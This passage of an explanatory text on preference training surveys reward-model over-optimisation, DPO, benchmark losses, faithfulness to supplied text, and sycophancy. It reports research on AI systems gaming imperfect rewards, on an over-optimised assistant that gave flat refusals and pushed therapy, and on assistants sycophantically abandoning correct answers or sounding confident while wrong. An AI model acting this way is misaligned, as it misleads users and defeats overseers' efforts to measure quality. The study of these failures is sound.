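The loss also depends only on how likely the two responses are relative to each other. It can decrease while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster, and the lost probability goes to responses that no reviewer has compared. PPO would at least sample such responses and score them with the reward model.

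### When the score rises and quality falls

Choosing responses by an imperfect score favors those the score overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the simplest case, where the score is true quality plus random noise. If quality and noise both follow a bell curve and vary equally, half of any apparent gain is real on average. The score therefore overstates the improvement, but choosing a higher-scoring response still improves quality on average.

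As training moves the policy towards text that was rare in the reward model's data, the policy becomes more likely to produce responses that the reward model overrates. The learned score can then keep rising while true quality levels off or declines, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Measuring this with people would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They treated its scores as the "gold" standard of true quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and used them to optimise a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. Because the gold model could easily score every response, the researchers could track true quality, as they had defined it, throughout the optimisation.

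The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

- for best-of-N, gold score = d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning, gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The coefficient a measures how quickly optimisation helps at first, and b measures how quickly the benefit wears off. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it had some success in predicting results for samples of up to 60,000.

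Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the results, but training on the same data four times didn't. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

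Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy did not improve. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away from that starting point sooner, much as ending training early would have done. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, perhaps because some of its changes to the policy were unrelated to reward. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be quite wrong for another.

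### Signs of over-optimisation at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues (2022) had already seen a similar pattern at Anthropic while training assistants on human comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they split the comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the policy with one and checked it with the other. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but the second model's scores later fell below the first's. The scores diverged less when the reward models were larger. The test can miss flaws that both reward models share, and the researchers do not consider it conclusive.

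They also found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes, this is because the gain in reward is proportional to the change in probability, while the divergence grows roughly with the square of that change. In the example with two answers, raising B's probability from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.1 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.02. Raising it to 0.6 doubles the gain but quadruples the divergence, to 0.08. Bai and colleagues suggest that most of their training stayed in this range of small changes, where the policy may mainly have been selecting among things the original model could already do.

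Their KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001. The divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted at most about 0.1 from the reward, and they thought it might be unnecessary. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the explicit penalty was not the main constraint on the policy.

An earlier, over-optimised version of Anthropic's assistant often recommended therapy or professional help when a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this to their comparisons of responses to harmful requests, in which reviewers picked the more harmful response. The data therefore showed what to avoid but contained few thoughtful replies to difficult requests. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored extremely well. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

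A more general remedy was to keep collecting comparisons. Bai and colleagues had reviewers compare responses from the latest policies, then trained new reward models on the old and new data together. This gives the reward model examples of the high-scoring responses it would otherwise have to score without having trained on similar ones. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, reviewers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture to one trained only on the original comparisons.

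### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects over-optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, true quality varies among responses along a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The possible improvement over the reference model is then at most:

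σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a response in the data is also a candidate for a new prompt. If K is the smaller term, the policy could still improve by moving further from the reference model. If the term with M is smaller, the amount of data limits improvement, and moving further risks fitting the reward model's errors. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

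To test the part about data, Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with newer models. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They then used the proxies to select among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true score each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M.

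If this is right, extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only about 40%. The exact curve is less certain, since plain ln M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (99.0%) and fitted slightly better when the labels contained noise. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better.

The theory also assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside the data. Real reward models generalise to new responses, and the formula is probably a rough guide rather than a strict limit. Aouad and colleagues either selected the best response or reweighted a fixed set of samples with the formula for the ideal policy. They did not train a policy or use human judgements.

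### Does DPO avoid the problem?

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether this prevents over-optimisation. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

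For all three methods, win rates first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. With a small β, the best results came after only a quarter of the data, and further training made the summaries worse. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, although these methods don't train a separate reward model. IPO was less prone to the decline, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none. The decline was worst for the smallest model under every method.

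Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Training statistics were also little help in detecting it. With DPO and SLiC, how accurately a policy's implied rewards predicted reviewers' choices was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries. The probability of preferred responses fell during training, but the summaries at first improved as it fell, so a developer cannot treat the fall itself as a warning.

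Later work has mostly confirmed that DPO can over-optimise, though it also suggests that better data help. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO made a model write overlong, pointlessly repetitive answers. Its method, RoPO, also restricts changes inside the network, and it beat the other preference methods in the paper's tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

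*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) is a partial exception. The researchers ran several rounds of DPO, with better responses in each, and found no consistent sign of the problem. Scores on school maths and general knowledge stayed largely stable, and truthfulness did not fall systematically. When the researchers kept the original responses and updated only the reference model, the resulting policies won fewer comparisons on unfamiliar prompts. These results fit Anthropic's experience with fresh data. But stable benchmark scores are weaker evidence than win rates measured at many values of β, because answers can become longer and more repetitive without affecting a maths score.

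Several newer methods try to account for uncertainty in the reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) argues that RLHF and DPO both treat an estimated reward as if it were exact, so they may prefer a response with a high but very uncertain reward to one that is reliably good. The paper's version of DPO is pessimistic about such cases. Other researchers lower a reward model's score when that score is uncertain, or merge several reward models into one.

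*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative training on fixed data can make reward hacking worse when a reasoning model later learns from its own output. No one has yet shown that any method lets developers stop checking a policy's responses against fresh human judgements.

### Losses on public benchmarks

Training for a high reward can also damage abilities that the reward model hardly measures. After RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues' models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks: SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), and a French-to-English translation set. The researchers call such losses an "alignment tax".

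A plausible explanation is that more than 96% of the training prompts were in English, so the policy got little reward for translating French well. The KL penalty only covers responses to training prompts, and it compares the policy with the supervised model rather than with GPT-3. Some of the loss may therefore have occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

Ouyang and colleagues repaired much of the damage by mixing pretraining into the reinforcement learning. Alongside the PPO updates, the model kept learning to predict the next token in ordinary documents. This added a term to the objective:

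average [r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x))] + γ · average ln π(document)

π_SFT is the reference model, and γ sets the weight of the pretraining text. The researchers call this version PPO-ptx, and it is the model they usually mean by InstructGPT. It greatly reduced the benchmark losses, and reviewers liked its responses about as much as those of the version without the mix. There were small costs elsewhere. The larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, and the smallest was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

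Such losses are not inevitable, as Bai and colleagues reported that their training improved results on almost all the language-processing benchmarks they used. They also warned that benchmarks with a rigid answer format can be misleading after reinforcement learning. Training concentrates a model's probability on a narrower range of responses, so the model may rarely use the wording of any of the answers on a multiple-choice test. A lower score can then partly reflect a change in wording rather than a lost ability.

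## Staying true to the request and the supplied material

Although InstructGPT did worse at reading comprehension, reviewers in the same experiment found that it made things up about half as often as GPT-3 when a task called for information from the prompt alone. Both results concern text that the user supplies, but the tests measure different kinds of success, and SFT and reinforcement learning affected the two results differently.

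### One leaflet, three tests

Suppose a user pastes in a tourist leaflet that misprints the Eiffel Tower's completion date as 1899, ten years too late, and writes, "Using only this leaflet, tell me in one sentence when the tower was finished." A response can pass or fail three separate tests.

| Response | Follows the request | Supported by the leaflet | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower was finished in 1899. | Yes | Yes | No |
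| The tower was finished in 1889. | No | No | Yes |
| The leaflet has 1899, which is probably a misprint. The tower was finished in 1889. | No | In part | Yes |
| According to the leaflet, the tower was finished in 1899. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last response passes all three because it makes a claim only about the leaflet. The third breaks the request by using outside knowledge and taking two sentences, but many users would be better off with it. A reviewer comparing the two has to decide how much the warning matters. The developer of a contract-search tool might tell reviewers to prefer the last response, while the developer of a general assistant might tell them to prefer the third. Either way, the reward model is trained only on which response the reviewer preferred.

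### What each stage did for InstructGPT

In the first large result on keeping to supplied material, Ouyang and colleagues reported that reviewers flagged invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's responses to closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Reviewers also found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more often, but it still had difficulty with requests that contained several, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

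The paper shows the SFT model's rate of invention only in a chart. A saved copy of OpenAI's announcement gives the numbers behind its own version of the chart: 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT model and 17.2% for InstructGPT. OpenAI does not explain why the last figure differs from the paper's 21%. With either figure, the improvement came from the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then reversed part of it, at least doubling the SFT model's rate.

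This fits what is known about how SFT teaches guessing. A reviewer who summarises an article works from the same text the model receives, so every fact in a good summary is in the prompt, and the model can learn to take facts from there. A demonstration can teach the model to guess when it contains facts that are not in the prompt and that the model has never learned.

It is less clear why reinforcement learning made things worse. Reviewers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when they produced the training comparisons, so they could have preferred a fuller answer with an invented detail. Length alone might also explain the increase, because reviewers flagged whole responses and a longer response has more places for an invention. If 2% of all claims were invented, independently of each other, reviewers would flag 7.8% of responses with four claims and 16.6% of responses with nine. On a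 separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model was producing very short or degenerate responses. If it did so in closed-domain tasks too, its 7.8% rate makes it look more truthful than it was. A count of invented claims per hundred claims would show whether length explains the difference, but InstructGPT's reviewers did not record one.

The stages had the opposite effects on answers to questions about the world. TruthfulQA has 817 short questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The table shows automatic scores for the largest models. "RL" models were trained with the reward model alone, and "RL + text" models also kept training on ordinary documents. The TruthfulQA figures are percentages of answers. The others are F1 scores out of 100, which measure how much a response's words overlap with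 those of the expected answer.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RL | RL + text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC, with examples | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

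SFT made the model's answers true much more often, but nearly half of its true answers were uninformative. Almost all of the gain in answers that were both true and informative came with reinforcement learning.

The size of that gain depends heavily on the prompt. The figures above come from a prompt with six example questions and answers. When the researchers also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, InstructGPT's share of true and informative answers fell from 68.9% to 31.5%. GPT-3's share barely changed, at 24.2%, so InstructGPT's lead shrank from 44 percentage points to 7. In the paper's introduction, the researchers describe InstructGPT as truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the results section they call the improvements "small but significant". Ouyang and colleagues removed the word "twice" from the version published after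 peer review.

The last four rows test reading comprehension. A DROP question might give a paragraph of census figures and ask which age group was second largest. SQuAD's prompt tells the model to answer "Not in background" if the passage doesn't contain the answer, so it comes close to testing whether the model stays within a document.

Most of the decline in DROP scores without examples in the prompt happened during SFT, but it may have been largely due to how the model worded its answers. If the expected answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "The 25 to 44 age group had the second most people", the answer is right, but only three of its eleven words match, which gives an F1 of 43 on a plain count of shared words. When the prompt included worked examples showing the expected form, the SFT model did about as well as GPT-3.

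The losses from reinforcement learning are harder to explain away, since they amount to 8 to 14 points even with examples. One possible cause was that the KL penalty kept the policy close to the SFT model rather than to GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on their smallest model by using GPT-3 as the reference model, and found that even a penalty 100 times the default did not reverse the losses. Mixing ordinary documents into the training data reversed most of them.

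### Checking a page and checking the world

Reviewers can probably judge whether a response fits a document more reliably than whether it is true. For example, if a summary makes ten claims about a 600-word article, a reviewer can read the article in a few minutes and look for each claim. If a claim isn't there, the article doesn't support it, and the reviewer can see this without any expertise.

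Checking ten claims in answer to an open question is much more work. Each claim may need its own search, sources may conflict, and failing to find a claim doesn't show that it is false. At three minutes per claim, checking one response would take half an hour, and ranking nine responses would take four and a half hours. OpenAI generally told reviewers to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for, which avoids some bad labels but leaves fewer labels for specialist subjects. Reviewers who neither skip a response nor check it have to judge it by how plausible it looks, and they miss errors.

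The reward model can also compare a response with a supplied article, because the article is part of the prompt it receives. For facts about the world, it has only what it learned in its own training. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy, so the policy may well have stored many facts that the reward model lacked.

This advantage shrinks as the document gets longer. Reviewers are unlikely to reread a 200-page contract for every comparison, but they would have to read all of it to check a claim that something is missing, such as a penalty clause.

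Reviewers' comparisons of responses may improve a model's results on TruthfulQA more than on other tests of world knowledge. Educated reviewers can often recognise popular misconceptions without research, so their comparisons could teach a model to avoid them. They would do little to teach it facts that reviewers neither know nor look up.

### Scores after each stage in open models

Results from newer models fit that pattern. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for each stage of training Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, first with SFT, then with DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks (RLVR).

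IFEval tests whether models follow instructions that software can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. PopQA consists of short factual questions, many of them about obscure people and works. AlpacaEval 2 again gives win rates decided by a language-model judge. TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test here, so its scores aren't comparable with InstructGPT's.

| Test | 8B, SFT | 8B, DPO | 8B, RLVR | 70B, SFT | 70B, DPO | 70B, RLVR |
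|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| DROP | 61.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 74.3 |
| PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 | 55.7 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |

Preference training had by far the largest effect on TruthfulQA, adding 9 points to the smaller model's score and 12 to the larger model's. On PopQA, the smaller model's score didn't change and the larger model's fell by 2 points. If DPO had given the models more facts, their PopQA scores should have risen too. More likely, it changed which of several familiar answers a model favours, which helps the model avoid misconceptions but doesn't help it recall an obscure birthplace.

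Reading comprehension barely changed in the smaller model, and in the larger one it fell by 3 points during DPO, while that model's AlpacaEval score nearly doubled. Lambert describes the preference stage as a substantial boost to "chattiness" that also improves other skills. A judge's preference for the DPO model's responses seems to be poor evidence that the model reads documents more accurately.

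Instruction following improved at every stage, though the 70-billion-parameter model gained little after SFT. In the 405-billion-parameter version, the IFEval score rose from 82.4 to 85.0 with DPO and to 86.0 with RLVR, while the PopQA score stayed within 0.3 points of its starting value. The IFEval gains came partly from training on the benchmark's own types of constraint. Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 30,000 training prompts covering 25 types, and the RLVR stage rewarded the model for satisfying such constraints.

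DROP scores also need some caution. In the same evaluation, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 34.2 and the 7B version scored 54.4, though the larger model is surely not worse at reading comprehension. Lambert and colleagues explain that many of the lowest scores come from models that repeat themselves or don't use the required answer format.

These tables also have no column for the base model, so they can't show the effect of SFT, which had the largest effect on invented content in InstructGPT. They are only indirectly connected to human feedback, because language models generated the preference data, and two human-written collections, OpenAssistant and No Robots, supplied fewer than 2% of the SFT prompts.

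In a more recent comparison, Becker and colleagues tested the checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct model on questions about varied subjects and counted the claims that a fact-checking program could support. The DPO checkpoint made more supported claims than the SFT checkpoint but also refused more often. After RLVR, a larger share of the claims had support. The later stages therefore seem to have helped with facts, a better result than PopQA suggests for Tülu 3. The tests differ, though, because PopQA questions each require one particular fact, while a model writing a long answer can choose facts it is more likely to get right.

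The SFT checkpoint is not a clean starting point either. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), OLMo 3 Instruct's SFT started from a model already fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning and used about 2.2 million examples, many of them from OpenAI's models. The later preference data included pairs judged by a GPT model. The improvement between checkpoints is real, but human reviewers may not have caused it.

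### Reasoning models

Much recent reinforcement learning trains models to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, and researchers disagree about how this affects factual accuracy. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) tested models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. All four reasoning models trained with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, including DeepSeek-R1, became more accurate. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone became less accurate, as did those trained only by SFT on a stronger model's reasoning.

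The groups also differ in their developers, sizes and data, so the comparison doesn't establish that the two stages protect each other. DeepSeek-R1 is a very large model from a full commercial pipeline, while the models trained with reinforcement learning alone included a 7-billion-parameter research release. The paper hypothesizes that reinforcement learning is unstable without prior SFT.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), which also tested DeepSeek-R1, reached the conclusion in its title. It compared each reasoning model with an ordinary one, such as R1 with DeepSeek-V3. However, several of the reasoning models were trained with SFT on R1's written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The paper also used different tests. One of them, HaluEval, counts it as a hallucination when a model misjudges an answer that somebody else supplied,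 so a model could recall more facts than before and still score worse.

### Rewarding checked facts

If reviewers can't check every claim, a developer can try to have software check them and train the model on the results. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) observed in *FLAME* that ordinary SFT and reinforcement learning often led models to produce more false facts. They traced part of the increase to demonstrations containing facts that were new to the model, so choosing more accurate demonstrations did not necessarily help.

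In their method, FLAME, Lin and colleagues separated requests that call for facts, such as one about the Commodore 64 computer, from those that don't, such as one about how a child would feel after a fall. For the factual requests, they replaced the demonstrations and added preference pairs based on factual accuracy. Becker and colleagues found no benefit from FLAME, but they tested only the supervised fine-tuning half.

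*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a stricter reward. Software retrieves documents about the subject of a response and gives a reward of 1 if the documents contradict nothing in the response and 0 otherwise. The paper applies this to Qwen3 8B, a finished reasoning model, and compares it with SFT and DPO on responses that scored well for factual support. In long answers, SFT lowered the average hallucination rate only from 61.9% to 60.9%, and DPO lowered it to 53.4%. In short answers, the reductions were 0.4 and 3.4 points. Reinforcement learning with the all-or-nothing reward reduced hallucination more than any other method compared.

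With a reward like this, the simplest way for a model to score better is to write less. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing the check. A response with five claims then earns the reward 77% of the time, and one with twenty claims 36% of the time. Rewarding the share of supported claims doesn't solve this, because a response with one safe claim scores 100%, while one with nineteen supported claims out of twenty scores 95%.

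The paper limited such losses by stopping training if the score on any test of general usefulness fell by more than 10%. This rule is sensible, but it guaranteed part of the "keep the skills" result in the title. The paper doesn't show how much more truthful the model could have become if a developer had accepted a larger loss.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) bases the reward on signals in the model's internal activity that indicate when a claim is likely to be a hallucination. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for correcting or withdrawing the claim. SFT on examples of corrections raised the rate of successful corrections by only 2 to 4%, so a second attempt added examples of withdrawn claims. In a test of both how often a model hallucinated and how it dealt with the hallucinations, this second SFT model reduced hallucinations less than a third as much as reinforcement learning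 did. It also successfully withdrew false claims more than 3.5 times as often as it corrected them, and withdrawing a claim makes an answer more accurate but less informative. The paper did not fully evaluate the SFT model and used only one training run for these figures.

In these two experiments reinforcement learning clearly did better than SFT, but Becker and colleagues provide a counterexample. They gave the OLMo 3 7B base model only SFT, on demonstrations from which they had removed claims the model could not recall. On questions about varied subjects, a larger share of its claims were supported than at any stage of the official OLMo 3 Instruct model, and it made about as many supported claims. So the method doesn't always reduce detail, although it did in biographies. However, the comparison doesn't measure many other things the official model has to do, such as calling software functions.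 Nobody has yet tested whether the gains from better demonstrations add to those from a reward for accuracy.

Checking responses against outside sources can also conflict with a request to stay within a document. In the leaflet example, the user asked only for what the leaflet says. A reward based on retrieved web pages would still give 0 to "The tower was finished in 1899", which the leaflet supports, and 1 to the answer that ignored the instruction. A developer who wants responses to be both factually accurate and faithful to supplied text needs to check some against outside sources and others against the text, and needs a way to tell which check to use for each request.

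### What scores of finished models can show

Public tables of finished models are more up to date than most of these experiments, but they provide little evidence about human feedback. One such table, by Ettinger and colleagues, compares OLMo 3.1 Think with models of similar size. It includes results on IFBench, a newer test of instruction following with less familiar constraints.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | PopQA |
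|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 Think 32B | 93.8 | 68.1 | 30.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | 85.8 | 36.4 | 37.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 86.5 | 37.3 | 30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.4 | 31.3 | 30.2 |

Three of the four models follow about 86% of the prompts in IFEval, the familiar test, but only 31% to 37% in the newer one. IFEval evidently measures, in large part, skill at its own constraints. From OLMo 2 to OLMo 3.1, instruction following improved greatly while recall of obscure facts got worse. Post-training may not be the cause of this trade-off, because the two models also have different base models and one of them reasons at length before answering.

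Leaderboards that test whether commercial assistants stay within a supplied document can't isolate the effect of post-training. As *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains, developers of closed models don't offer a version without post-training for comparison. Any difference between two models could equally come from their size or pretraining data. The paper therefore runs its main tests on Tülu 3 at two sizes and OLMo 2 at one, using all the checkpoints from base to final model, though these cover only two training recipes.

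The models that researchers can study at each stage of training learned mostly from preferences produced by other language models rather than people. ChatGPT, for which OpenAI is hiring hundreds of reviewers, has no public checkpoints. InstructGPT, a model from 2022, remains unusual in combining human demonstrations, human comparisons and published results for each stage.

Researchers can use Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the models Laubrock studied, to test whether the order of the stages matters. It went through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO and a final alignment stage, and its developers released a checkpoint after each. If DPO raises TruthfulQA scores and leaves PopQA scores unchanged in this model too, the pattern in Tülu 3 probably doesn't depend on DPO coming directly after SFT.

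## Answers that please or persuade without being right

Reviewers who don't check an answer may prefer one that agrees with the user or sounds confident, even if it is wrong. Reinforcement learning can then make such answers more common. The best-studied case is sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief even when that belief is wrong.

### Agreeing with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2. The assistants also gave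 warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to have written it. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often repeated the error, though they could name the right poet when asked.

Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so these tests could not show whether the feedback was the cause. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression on these labels correctly predicted the reviewer's choice for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

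Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of reviewers' preferences, though not always the strongest. Reviewers also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. GPT-4 labelled which response was more truthful, so errors it missed could have distorted the estimates.

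Strong optimisation can still magnify a preference this small. If reviewers choose the agreeing one of two equally likely responses 56% of the time, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 chooses it 92% of the time.

In another experiment, users stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. It scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time.

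Crowd-workers showed a similar pattern. Five of them judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. These results probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary answers, because the researchers used a reward model to pick each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts. But the crowd-workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and those users may like a correction even less.

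Optimising for the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 responses made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a wrong attribution. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model gave biased feedback and repeated wrong attributions more often. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. The researchers point out that a reward model strongly penalising sycophancy should have removed it during training.

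The reward model consistently selected less sycophantic responses when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation. It could evidently identify some of the more truthful responses, but gave other qualities more weight without the request.

### Sounding sure

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how crowd-workers judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, and a separate group marked whether each response contained any of ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while false claims and details that misrepresented the request lowered it much less.

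The researchers suspected that a confident tone made errors harder to notice. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, then asked crowd-workers to mark the errors. They also carefully checked 300 examples for each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates.

Crowd-workers missed more factual errors in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. They even got the direction of one difference wrong. According to the crowd-workers, cautious responses contained factual errors more often than responses written without special instructions. The researchers' own checks found the opposite, apparently because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. (These results exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24% of responses.)

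Asking reviewers to flag factual errors separately would therefore not remove the bias, since tone affects the flags too. Reviewers' general impressions of a response also seem to affect the flags. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd-workers a model's response to a different prompt. The workers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false.

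Overall scores rose with perceived assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Good answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't show that reviewers reward confidence for its own sake. The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is even weaker. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. But the two models differ in size, developer and data, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

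### When optimisation amplifies agreement

If reviewers slightly favour agreement, it might seem obvious that RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues prove that the result depends on how the scores are distributed. Consider a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the reference model's possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. The ideal policy, as before, reweights these responses by exp(r/β). Let:

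- p be the reference model's probability of agreeing
- m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing responses
- m₀ be the same average among correcting responses

After optimisation, the probability of agreeing is p·m₁/(p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀). The change from the reference model is therefore:

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/(p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Sycophancy on this prompt increases if m₁ is larger than m₀ and decreases if it is smaller. The exponential function gives the highest scores far more weight than the rest, so strong optimisation favours whichever kind of response is over-represented among them, even if its average score is lower. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the reference model almost never agrees with the false belief, so optimisation then has little sycophancy to amplify.

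When optimisation is weak (β is large), exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The condition then reduces to comparing average rewards, so sycophancy rises if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones.

The two conditions can imply opposite changes in the rate of agreement. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually clear and tactful, score 5. Agreement has the higher average score, 1 against 0.5. If the reference model agrees half the time, weak optimisation at β = 10 raises the rate of agreement to 51%. Stronger optimisation at β = 1 makes the few excellent corrections much more likely, and the rate falls to 15%. A few very persuasive agreeing responses could instead raise it.

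Best-of-N selection follows the same logic, and increases sycophancy when agreeing responses are over-represented near the top of the reward model's ranking.

### Why winning most comparisons is not enough

To connect the scores with reviewers' choices, Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic, B. Take every pair made up of one agreeing and one correcting response, and let P be the probability that reviewers prefer the agreeing one. Then:

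B = average of ln(P/(1 − P))

Each pair is weighted by how often the reference model would produce it. With unlimited data and a Bradley-Terry formula that can reproduce reviewers' choices exactly, B equals the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting responses. If B is then positive, weak optimisation increases sycophancy.

Log-odds give lopsided results a lot of weight, so reviewers can prefer the agreeing response in most comparisons and it can still end up with the lower average reward. For example, suppose there are ten equally likely pairs. In nine, reviewers choose the agreeing response 60% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.41 per pair. In the tenth, the agreeing response endorses something obviously dangerous and reviewers choose it 1% of the time, which gives −4.60. The average is about −0.09, so the correcting response has the higher average reward even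 though reviewers choose the agreeing one in 54% of all comparisons.

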